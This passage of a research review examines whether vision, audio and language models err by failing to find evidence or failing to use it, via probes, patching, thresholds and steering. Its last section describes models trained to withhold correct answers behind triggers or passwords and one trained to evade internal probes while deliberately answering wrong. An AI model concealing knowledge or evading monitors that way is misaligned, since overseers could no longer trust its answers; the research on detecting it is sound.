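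These measures describe how concentrated attention is, not whether it falls on the evidence. A map focused on the wrong object gets the same score as one focused just as tightly on the right object, so the near-zero correlations don't directly test Liu and colleagues' claim. Attention maps do contain some information about errors. A small network trained on the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725 on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. A probe on LLaVA's internal state reached 0.956 at the best layer, though a linear probe on the final state reached only 0.620.

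Mann and colleagues' sample of 100 wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5 comes closer to supporting the claim. In about 15%, attention was ideal, forming a single tight cluster on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was one. This standard is stricter than Liu and colleagues' above-average attention, and no answer about an absent object can meet it, so the two results are compatible. The 15% would be more informative alongside the share of correct answers with ideal attention. If the two shares were equal, we could again infer nothing about the cause of the errors. Attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct answers, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining.

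An example from Mann and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from an attention map what a model has perceived. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma attended sharply to the dog and wrongly answered "No". A map centred on the dog doesn't show that the model picked out the collar, which was the evidence it needed. Using the logit lens, Mann and colleagues found that support for "Yes" rose through the first ten layers before later layers suppressed it. The rise could reflect the collar, or it could be a general lean towards "Yes" that would also appear for a dog without one.

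In the other example, LLaVA's answer for the number of baseball players in an image of three was four, with a probability of 0.92, although its attention formed three clusters. Mann and colleagues infer that the model identified three regions and then translated them into the wrong number. But three clusters of attention don't establish that the model had counted three players, and even a count that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer, as in the counting vision transformers.

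Their interventions show that the models depend on the patches they attend to. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, although masking a random 30% might also lower it somewhat. The causal evidence for the probe is weaker. Removing the five units in LLaVA that mattered most to the probe lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% on 200 questions, a difference of four answers.

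### Text that the model reads as an image

Some systems turn long texts into images because a page can take fewer image tokens than text tokens. Researchers can then also emphasise the evidence by printing it in larger letters. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first repeated the attention analysis on such pages, using four models and questions from HotpotQA. Attention to the annotated evidence rose in the second half of the layers. It was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones, though somewhat lower in two of the models.

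Zeng and colleagues then enlarged the annotated evidence to 1.5 times its normal size and tested Qwen3-VL 8B again on 1,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Enlarging the evidence corrected about a third of the errors (21.9% of all answers) but made about a sixth of the correct answers wrong (5.5% of all answers). They conclude that the main difficulty is using evidence the model has already found.

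Larger letters also make the evidence easier to read, and Zeng and colleagues' controls don't rule out this explanation. The table compares several ways of changing the page for the same model. The last row is their method, which enlarges the words the model attends to most in the second half of its layers.

| Change to the page | Word-overlap score on HotpotQA | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 268 |
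| Enlarge the whole page slightly | 41.4 | 292 |
| Enlarge random patches | 41.8 | 301 |
| Change brightness, adapted from Liu and colleagues | 40.5 | 268 |
| Change contrast, adapted from Liu and colleagues | 41.6 | 268 |
| Enlarge the words with the most attention | 46.9 | 291 |

Enlarging the whole page uses about as many tokens as enlarging the selected words, but it spreads a 9% increase over every word, so no word becomes much easier to read. This control shows that the extra tokens have to go to the right words. It does not show whether those words needed to be more legible or more prominent.

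The brightness and contrast rows are more informative because these edits mark the evidence without giving it more tokens. They raised the score by less than 2 points. If the model had already read the evidence and was only giving it too little weight, marking it might have been enough. Zeng and colleagues offer another explanation, that dimming the surrounding text removes context the model needs.

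Results on blurred pages further support the perception account. In this experiment, Zeng and colleagues' method raised the score by 6.8 points on clean pages and by 17.6 points on moderately blurred ones. Enlargement helped more when the letters were hard to read, as one would expect if it works partly by making them legible.

Legibility can't be the whole explanation either. The unaided model scored 67.0 on pages with only the two relevant paragraphs, but 39.4 when eight irrelevant paragraphs were added. The font was apparently the same size, so the model could read it well enough to answer many of the questions it missed on the fuller page. Those errors seem to come from the competing text. As with long prompts, the model may have failed to select the right passage, or it may have found the passage and then given too much weight to another.

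### Which sounds affect the answer

Attention weights only indirectly measure what a model relies on. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a more direct measure for models that answer questions about recordings. They built 1,000 ten-second scenes from separate sounds, such as a dog barking and a door slamming, over neutral background noise. Because they placed the sounds, they knew exactly when each one occurred. The questions asked whether a sound was present, which of two came first, or how often one occurred.

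For each answer, Morais and colleagues silenced the recording in half-second windows, in several random orders, and recorded how much each window changed the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". Averaging over the orders gives an estimate of the window's Shapley value, its share of the effect on the answer. They call an answer grounded if the sound in question has above-average influence for its length:

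$$D_T = \frac{\text{average influence per window of the sound}}{\text{average influence per window of the recording}} > 1$$

By this standard, between 66.6% and 72.5% of the wrong answers were grounded, depending on the model. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models usually find the relevant sound and then misinterpret it. They also report the share of grounded answers for all questions, right and wrong.

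| Model | Accuracy on unaltered scenes | Wrong answers that were grounded | All answers that were grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 55.0% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.0% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.3% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 78.4% | 72.5% | 72.4% |

The two columns on the right are almost the same, so knowing that an answer is grounded barely helps predict whether it is right. Within each model, answers were correct more often when the relevant sound had more influence, but the effect was modest. A rise of 0.1 in the sound's share of the total influence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.06 to 1.34.

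The standard for grounding is also easy to meet. Suppose three sounds fill half of a recording, and a model responds equally to all three but ignores the background. Each sound then has twice the average influence, so the answer counts as grounded whichever sound the question is about. The background influenced the models less than its length would predict, but when the sounds overlapped, the other sounds together influenced every model more than the one the question was about.

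For questions about order or number, the evidence is a relation between sounds. A model that reacts to a bark and a slam without registering which came first has not located the evidence it needs. Morais and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the scenes so that the right answer changed, for example by removing a sound or reversing the order of two. Qwen3-Omni changed its answer in 45.9% of these cases and Audio Flamingo Next in 22.8%, so even the most responsive model kept its answer more than half the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models usually have the evidence and only misinterpret it.

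### Missing facts and missing words

Two other accounts describe more specifically what a model lacks when it looks at the right thing but answers wrongly. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied questions that need a fact from outside the image, such as the native region of an insect in a photograph. In one example, a model placed the Mukden Palace in Beijing because it mistook the building for the Forbidden City. In another, the model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong region. A model could make either error while attending entirely to the palace or the moth, so an attention map could not distinguish them.

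Vo and colleagues separate them with a series of questions:

- **Does the model recognise the subject?** It must answer "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones. Otherwise the label is "unknown entity".
- **Does naming the subject help?** If the model recognises the subject but answers wrongly, the researchers put the name into the question. If it now answers correctly, the label is "unrecallable fact".
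- **Is the answer still wrong?** The label is then "unknown fact".

They applied this to four models, after removing questions that any of the models could answer from a blank image.

| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

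On this account, the most common problem is that the model lacks a fact, which better perception or better use of the image would not fix. The labels depend on the tests, however, and Vo and colleagues call them operational rather than causal. Confirming a name is easier than producing it, so a model may pass the first test without identifying the moth when it answers the original question. Naming the moth would then supply the missing identification, and the error would wrongly count as a failure to recall a fact. Probes on the models' internal states also barely distinguished facts the models failed to recall from facts they lacked, scoring 53.5 on average, compared with 49.8 for random guessing.

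This account doesn't extend easily to Liu and colleagues' questions, because a model needs no outside knowledge to copy the total from a receipt. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation closer to perception, which is that models handle a visual detail well when they have a word for it and poorly when they don't.

Shahgir and colleagues showed a model a marked item in one image and asked which of four items in a second image matched it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The items were either familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, or random squiggles. They also compared the model's internal states directly, choosing the candidate whose patch vectors were most similar to those of the marked item.

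| Model and shapes | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Comparison of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B, familiar | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, familiar | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

Written reasoning lets the 2B model match familiar shapes by name rather than visually. It didn't help with squiggles, and it made the 8B model much worse at them, apparently because the model generated misleading descriptions. Over successive layers, the logit lens decoded a star's patches as "triangle", then "pointed", then "star", but it produced no such clear labels for squiggles.

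Comparing two vectors gives better evidence than a trained probe would, because it requires no training on right answers. But the researchers choose which patches to compare and report the result from the best layer. The model may also never have moved the details of a squiggle out of its patches, which would be a failure to locate the evidence.

Teaching the models arbitrary names for the squiggles narrowed the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked better and relied less on names, so naming is not the only way to make the details usable. Like the explanation based on missing facts, this one fits some images better than others. Printed text already consists of words, so a lack of names probably doesn't explain why a model misreads a receipt.

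### Replacing a late internal state

Unlike the studies above, *Why Can't They Remember?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copied internal states from a successful run into a failed one, using models that take part in spoken conversations. In the first turn, the user's speech has a sound such as rain or a car horn in the background. The conversation moves on to other matters, and the model then answers a written question about which of four sounds was there. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 70% when the question came immediately to 56% when the conversation had 16 turns. Its accuracy on facts mentioned in the speech fell less, from 92% to 84%.

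A probe on the last token's state at layer 25 of 28 still identified the sound in 48% of the failed 16-turn conversations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 10%, since there were ten sounds in all. It is also well above the 25% expected from guessing among the question's four options.

They then took conversations the model had got wrong and replaced the last token's state at layer 25 with a state from another conversation.

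| Source of the replacement state | Accuracy on the failed conversations |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.13 |
| A conversation with a different sound | 0.17 |
| Another failed conversation with the same sound | 0.22 |
| A correctly answered conversation with the same sound | 0.75 |

Xiao and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by changing the model's attention. They increased the last token's attention to the first turn by up to eight times, or reduced its attention to the later turns, but accuracy hardly changed. The largest gain was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 when they targeted a random part of the conversation. They conclude that attention was not the main problem and that the model had kept the information about the sound in a form its last layers could not use.

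The patching result does not support that conclusion, because a clean state this late in the network would repair almost any earlier failure. Let $h$ be the last token's state at layer 25, and let $c$ be everything that the remaining layers read from earlier positions. The model's answer is then some function of the two:

$$\text{answer} = g(h, c)$$

The patch replaces $h$ with a state $h'$ from a conversation about rain that the model answered correctly, so neither $h$ nor any error that helped produce it affects the answer. The model may never have detected the rain, or detected it but failed to carry the information to the last token, or carried it there and then garbled it. In all three cases, $h'$ already contains what the last few layers need to answer "rain". At the last layer the argument is trivial, since replacing the last token's final state always gives the answer from the other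 conversation.

A state from a conversation about a car horn should lead to "car horn", and a state from a failed conversation should carry over whatever wrong answer the model was about to give there. These controls fail to repair the answer, which shows that the repair depends on the content of the new state and is not a side effect of disturbing the network. They don't show that the original state held the right content in the wrong form. The patch also can't show that the information survived in the failed conversation, because it brings in information from another one.

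The patch shows that the last few layers can produce the right answer when they receive a good state. For the conversations it repaired, this counts against a fault in those layers and places the problem earlier, where the model could have failed either to locate the evidence or to use it.

The attention experiments can't narrow this down much. They changed only the last token's attention, one layer at a time, and not the attention that carries the sound between earlier positions. If the vectors from the first turn no longer contained a clear trace of the rain, attending to them more strongly would not restore it. Each test also used 80 conversations, which left the results uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

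Patching eight layers earlier raised accuracy by at most 7 points, but Xiao and colleagues inserted the state from layer 25 into a layer that normally receives a different kind of vector. Copying each state into the layer it came from would be a fairer test. To find the fault, they could start at the positions of the first recording in the early layers and move towards the last token until a clean state is no longer necessary.

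A simpler check would be to remove the rain from the first recording, so that the model has no evidence to keep, distort or misreport, and apply the same patch at layer 25. If accuracy still rose to about 0.75, the patch would work just as well without the sound of rain in the input.

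## Models that always answer yes

A model can answer "yes" to every question and still contain information about which answers are correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe such a case. They asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its internal states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of that information was also in the model's output scores, readable without a probe.

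### Judging whether a conclusion follows

The task used 30 logical structures, each written out on 20 topics, for a total of 600 sets of premises. Each set appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differed from the true one by a single change in meaning. In total, 527 foils reversed the statement, usually by adding or removing a negation. Others swapped two names or two parts of the sentence, so that a module and an application exchanged roles, for example. The model had to reply with only YES or NO. It also said "yes" to 503 further foils, which were generated by fixed rules without a language model.

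A probe might succeed by learning the quirks of particular arguments. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each structure in turn. They chose the probe's layer using only the training structures, so the results aren't inflated by picking the best layer afterwards. The overall AUROC was 0.964, and no held-out structure scored below 0.90.

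Part of this success came from recognising implausible sentences. A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed, even though nothing left in the prompt determined the answer. On foils that used the same words in different roles, it scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This difference is the best evidence that the model compared the conclusion with the premises, but it comes from only 46 foils.

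### A good ranking behind a bad threshold

Villuri and colleagues compared the probe with a measure that needs no training, the difference between the logits of the two permitted answers:

$$m = z(\text{YES}) - z(\text{NO})$$

A model that has to choose between the two words answers "yes" whenever this margin is above zero. If every margin is above zero, the model always answers "yes", even if the margins are higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Here is a small invented example.

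| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Valid | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Invalid | 3.0 | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| Valid | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Invalid | 2.5 | Yes (wrong) | No |
| Invalid | 2.1 | Yes (wrong) | No |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the usual threshold of zero, the model gets three of six right, and with a threshold of 2.7 it gets five. The average margin is 2.95 and the standard deviation is 0.64, so the average is 2.95 / 0.64 = 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

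The real model, Qwen3 0.6B, had almost the same figures. Its margins had an AUROC of 0.887, their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and all 1,200 were positive. The model is close to a real example of the invented network in an earlier section, whose two logits contained the right label although it always gave the same answer. By the definitions used here, this is a use failure that happened very late, since the verdict was lost only when the model compared two scores.

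The margin may also reflect plausibility, as the probe did. The researchers report the test without premises only for the probe, so it is unclear how much of the margin's 0.887 depends on the logic.

### Three regimes

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Regime | Yes-no margin | Probe | Prediction |
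|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold repairs the answers, and so can a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Neither repair works without access to internal states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | No repair works |

Qwen3 0.6B's failure was mostly miscalibration. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096), so a smaller part of the failure was concealed.

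Given the limits of probes described earlier, the names of the other two regimes are too strong. "Concealed" doesn't necessarily mean that the model had a verdict ready to report, and "absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing. The prediction that no repair works is also too strong, because a model can reach an answer by writing out its reasoning when it doesn't reach that answer silently.

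### Moving the threshold

The researchers tested a prediction of the miscalibrated regime by fitting only the threshold on 29 structures and applying it to the other. A threshold of about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

This is about as much as any threshold could achieve. The average margins of valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both sets of margins follow bell curves of the same width, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages. Accuracy is then the share of a bell curve that lies below 1.72 / 2 = 0.86 standard deviations above its mean, or about 81%.

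Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid, which a user rarely would. A fitted threshold also depended on the wording of the question. Its accuracy on a different phrasing was 77–83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets and 63–75% when the offsets were about two standard deviations apart.

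Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. On 1,120 questions, they moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. So the examples mostly shifted the margins and did little to improve the model's logic, although they reordered individual questions somewhat (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what a new threshold can achieve, so reasoning must have improved the verdicts themselves.

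The offset also explained most of the effect of changing the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model whose margins are all on one side of zero must score 50% on a balanced test. It is more informative that, within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUROC.

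The offset was present before preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people like. Before that training, Qwen3 0.6B already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

### Shifting the threshold from inside

Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the model's internal states. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, did so on a related problem, whether a model should act in a given situation. They use two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, $F$ the share in which it acts when it shouldn't, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

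$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant it is to act. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time, so they needed opposite corrections.

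Dong and colleagues built a test from questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose threshold for answering "yes" they could measure well with written reasoning off, 18 said "yes" too rarely. Small models that always say "yes" are therefore one case of a more general problem with thresholds.

Steering changed the criterion without changing the weights. In Mistral-Small-24B, it raised the share of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered $c$ from +0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Eleven of 16 models became significantly more likely to act, but only four passed both controls. One control compared the shift with the effect of random directions, and the other removed known directions such as refusal. In a cleaner test, the researchers trained four models to imitate their own steered copies. The criterion shifted on every outside benchmark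 the researchers scored, while the AUROC of the answer probabilities stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's logit worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons. This is good evidence that a model's threshold can move separately from its ranking. It also supports the view that correcting the threshold doesn't require changing the model's internals.

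A bias towards "yes" can be a preference for the word itself. When asked about moral dilemmas, models often agree both that they approve of an action and that they oppose it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models on such dilemmas, varying the verdict, the answer word and the printed order separately. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer.

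### Larger models and letters as answers

The gap between the margin and the probe was much smaller in larger versions of Qwen3.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
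| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gap between probe and margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model scored lower on free answers because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of the 1,200 cases. It was right on 93.7% of the rest.

The shrinking gap is partly a ceiling effect, because two scores close to 1 can't differ by much. The probe's advantage fell less steeply as a share of the pairs that the margin ranked wrongly, from about two thirds at 0.6B to a little under half at 4B and 8B. The probe gave the right verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have made about 30 errors on questions the model got right. The concealed part is real in these models, but using it would add less than two points of accuracy.

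Changing the threshold could not fix some failures. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. A reversed ranking gives about 50% accuracy at best with any threshold. Reversing the sign of the margin would fix the ranking, but it takes some labelled examples to know that the sign is wrong. Villuri and colleagues think the model reached the right verdict but attached it to the wrong letter.

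A steering experiment is consistent with that explanation. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) fitted a direction to yes-no verdicts and added it three quarters of the way through the network. This shifted the model towards the answer meaning "correct" by 2.39 logits per unit. The shift was 1.30 logits when the answers were A and B, and 0.46 when the letters were swapped. Random directions had almost no effect. When the direction was added nine tenths of the way through, the effect with swapped letters was slightly negative (−0.16). The intermediate layers seem to contain a judgment that is partly independent of the answer words, while closer to the output the direction may be tied to particular words.

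### Mazes and free writing

To rule out plausibility as a clue, Villuri and colleagues built a task about an ant on a grid. The prompt lists moves, such as three units left and two units up, and proposes a final position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone does not reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500.

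Qwen3 0.6B again answered "yes" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The researchers classify this result as absence. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The results for shorter maze paths fit the main finding less well. The probe was 0.204 above chance and the margin only 0.087, so the output scores captured about 43% of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with more than 80% on the logic task. The maze is the better controlled task, and its results suggest that when a small model only partly works out the answer, the larger part of the problem can be that information inside the model doesn't reach its output.

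The researchers also tested the more usual setting, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They compared the probe with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. When two stronger language models judged the correctness of the 4B model's answers, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The tested models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone. The probe looked better when the researchers labelled answers by matching keywords (0.856, compared with 0.870 for the visible features), because those labels partly depended on the surface of the text.

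This result means that a probe has to do better than a reader could from what is visible, in addition to passing the controls for memorisation. It doesn't overturn earlier findings of hidden factual knowledge, which came from different questions and from answers that are mostly short names.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's output scored 0.727, and a probe for sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics questions scored only 0.033 higher, well within the margin of error. But Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found a large gap in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. When they inserted a wrong result into a chain of arithmetic, a probe detected the corrupted text with an AUROC above 0.98, while none of the uncertainty measures they list exceeded 0.70.

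A model can be sure of its next step whether or not an earlier one was wrong, though, so uncertainty is not quite the right comparison. A closer comparison would be the model's yes-no margin when asked whether the text contains an error. The probe was also close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

### Near-chance answers up to 72 billion parameters

All of the models in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were synthetic and in English. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reported a much larger gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Ding and Zhang used 80 questions from CLADDER, a benchmark of causal reasoning, in which the stated evidence contradicts common sense. One question describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer.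 They trained a probe on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense and tested it on these 80. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time.

The design has three strengths. A probe that had learned only common sense would have failed on the test questions, and a probe trained on random labels did far worse. The gap also appeared at layers the researchers had chosen in advance.

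Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B both answered "yes" to every question and scored 47.5%, the share of questions for which "yes" was correct. Ding and Zhang nevertheless argue that the low scores are not what a model would get by always answering "yes". They compared the probe with answers at the default threshold but never reported how well the yes-no margin ranked the questions, so the comparison lacks a margin baseline.

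Their published figures allow a rough check. If a model ranked the questions perfectly and only the threshold were wrong, its only errors would be the surplus "yes" or "no" answers. Its accuracy would then be 100% minus the difference between its share of "yes" answers and 47.5%.

| Model | Answered "yes" | Actual accuracy | Accuracy with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
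| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.0% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.8% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.5% | 50.0% | 55.0% |

A good ranking with a misplaced threshold could explain the answers from the 1.5B and 72B models, but not those from the 0.5B, 7B and 32B models, where a good ranking would have produced many more right answers. Because a misplaced threshold can't explain the whole result, this result is the best candidate so far for the concealed regime.

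It is still unclear what information the probe used. Each item had two versions, one asking whether the first thing caused the second and the other asking the reverse, so a probe might do well just by detecting the version. Ding and Zhang concede that their label was partly confounded with the question's format, and they rest their claim on a more controlled set of questions instead. But the models also answered those questions correctly. Qwen2.5 14B answered "yes" to all 48 questions about a direct cause and to none of the 96 others. The probe was also right every time, so there was no gap between its accuracy and the model's.

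Their patching result doesn't settle the matter. For 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong, they replaced the last token's state with one from a question it had answered correctly. This corrected 57.1% of the answers, compared with 31.0% when the state came from a random question. But they replaced the state after the last layer, so the patched model gave the other question's answer, which was sometimes also correct for the original question.

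The models also scored nearly perfectly when choosing between two arrows, one for each causal direction. But the correct arrow was always option A, so a preference for the first option would have given the same score. The researchers released the "yes" and "no" probabilities for every question, so the missing AUROC would be easy to calculate.

### Realigning knowledge and prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tried to close the gap by editing internal states. They trained two linear probes on the same state $h$. The knowledge probe, with weights $W_K$, predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe, with weights $W_P$, predicts the option that the model will choose. Each probe gives one score per option. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to $h$ that sets the prediction scores equal to the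 knowledge scores. Leaving out constant terms, the new state is

$$h' = h + W_P\,(W_P^\top W_P)^{-1}\,(W_K^\top h - W_P^\top h)$$

Suppose the prediction scores are 3 for option A and 1 for option B, and the knowledge scores are 1 and 2, so the model is about to choose A. KAPPA changes the state so that the prediction scores become 1 and 2, which favours B. In their experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the target scores by 10 or 30 to strengthen the intervention.

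| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Best accuracy with KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ (age) | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (GSM8K) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, TruthfulQA | 71.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% |

These gains are harder to attribute to a bad threshold than those from the yes-no task. The researchers chose prompts that led each model to pick the options about equally often and varied their order, so a fixed preference for one position can't explain a 20-point gap.

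Models may also have a preference against answering "undetermined". TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and BBQ tests social bias with questions that often cannot be answered from the text. Qwen2.5 7B chose the "undetermined" option 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe trained on thousands of labelled BBQ prompts can learn that "undetermined" is often right, so the gap may partly reflect knowledge of the benchmark. On general-knowledge tests, where such a rule would help less, the probe was hardly better than the model. For science and maths subjects in MMLU, its advantage was 0.2 points in both models.

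Steering a model towards a probe's answer, as KAPPA does, can raise accuracy whatever caused the original errors, so the gain doesn't show that the model had been failing to use knowledge it had. Directions from one benchmark mostly transferred poorly to others. When the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing from options, KAPPA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% and lowered it on maths from 91.6% to 90.7%.

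### Withheld and absent knowledge

Some models give wrong answers because someone has trained or told them to. The experimenter knows that these models can answer correctly, so they are a useful test of the concealed regime. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to it. The adapted method, the Probe of Internal Recognition, reads the model's state at the last token of each answer option. It uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and computes a direction from the average difference in state between the right option and the wrong ones. For a new question, it takes the option that scores highest along this direction as the one the model recognises.

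The table gives results for versions of Gemma 2 9B, along with the probe's score on questions the model could not answer in the first place. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

| Version of the model | Right option recognised | Same, on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Needs a password to answer correctly | 93% | about 30% |
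| Trained to disrupt its states on certain topics (circuit-broken) | 90% | about 30% |
| Before unlearning | 85% | – |
| After unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge | 39% | 35% |

The probe therefore separated knowledge that a model withheld from knowledge that unlearning had made inaccessible. Output-based detectors did quite well on two of these models, because those models gave their false answers with low confidence. For the model with a password, the internal detector had an AUROC of 0.89 and the output-based one 0.85. In a separate test, Gemma was prompted to deceive. As its false answers became more confident, the output-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal detector's stayed near 0.95. Internal access clearly helps detection in this case. But these models deceived because they were instructed or trained to, and ordinary errors may have a different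 cause.

Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the recognition direction. On questions that Gemma could answer, adding the direction at the tokens of a wrong option made the model choose that option with a probability of 0.189, compared with 0.005 for random directions of the same size. The result was similar in Phi-4, at 0.122. Later layers evidently respond to this direction at least some of the time.

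As another control, Dingeto added the direction that promotes the option's letter in the output, which had no effect (0.000). This control is limited because Dingeto added the direction at the option's tokens, not where the model produces its answer. An ablation also did not establish that the model needs the recognition direction to answer correctly.

A probe that detects nothing can also be misleading. Dingeto trained a version of Gemma to hide its answers and to keep the recognition signal near the level for questions whose answers it didn't know. Several other probes, including a non-linear one, also found nothing. Yet the model chose the right option only 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It must still have been computing the right answer somewhere to avoid it that reliably.

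## Medical errors that probes detect and interventions do not correct

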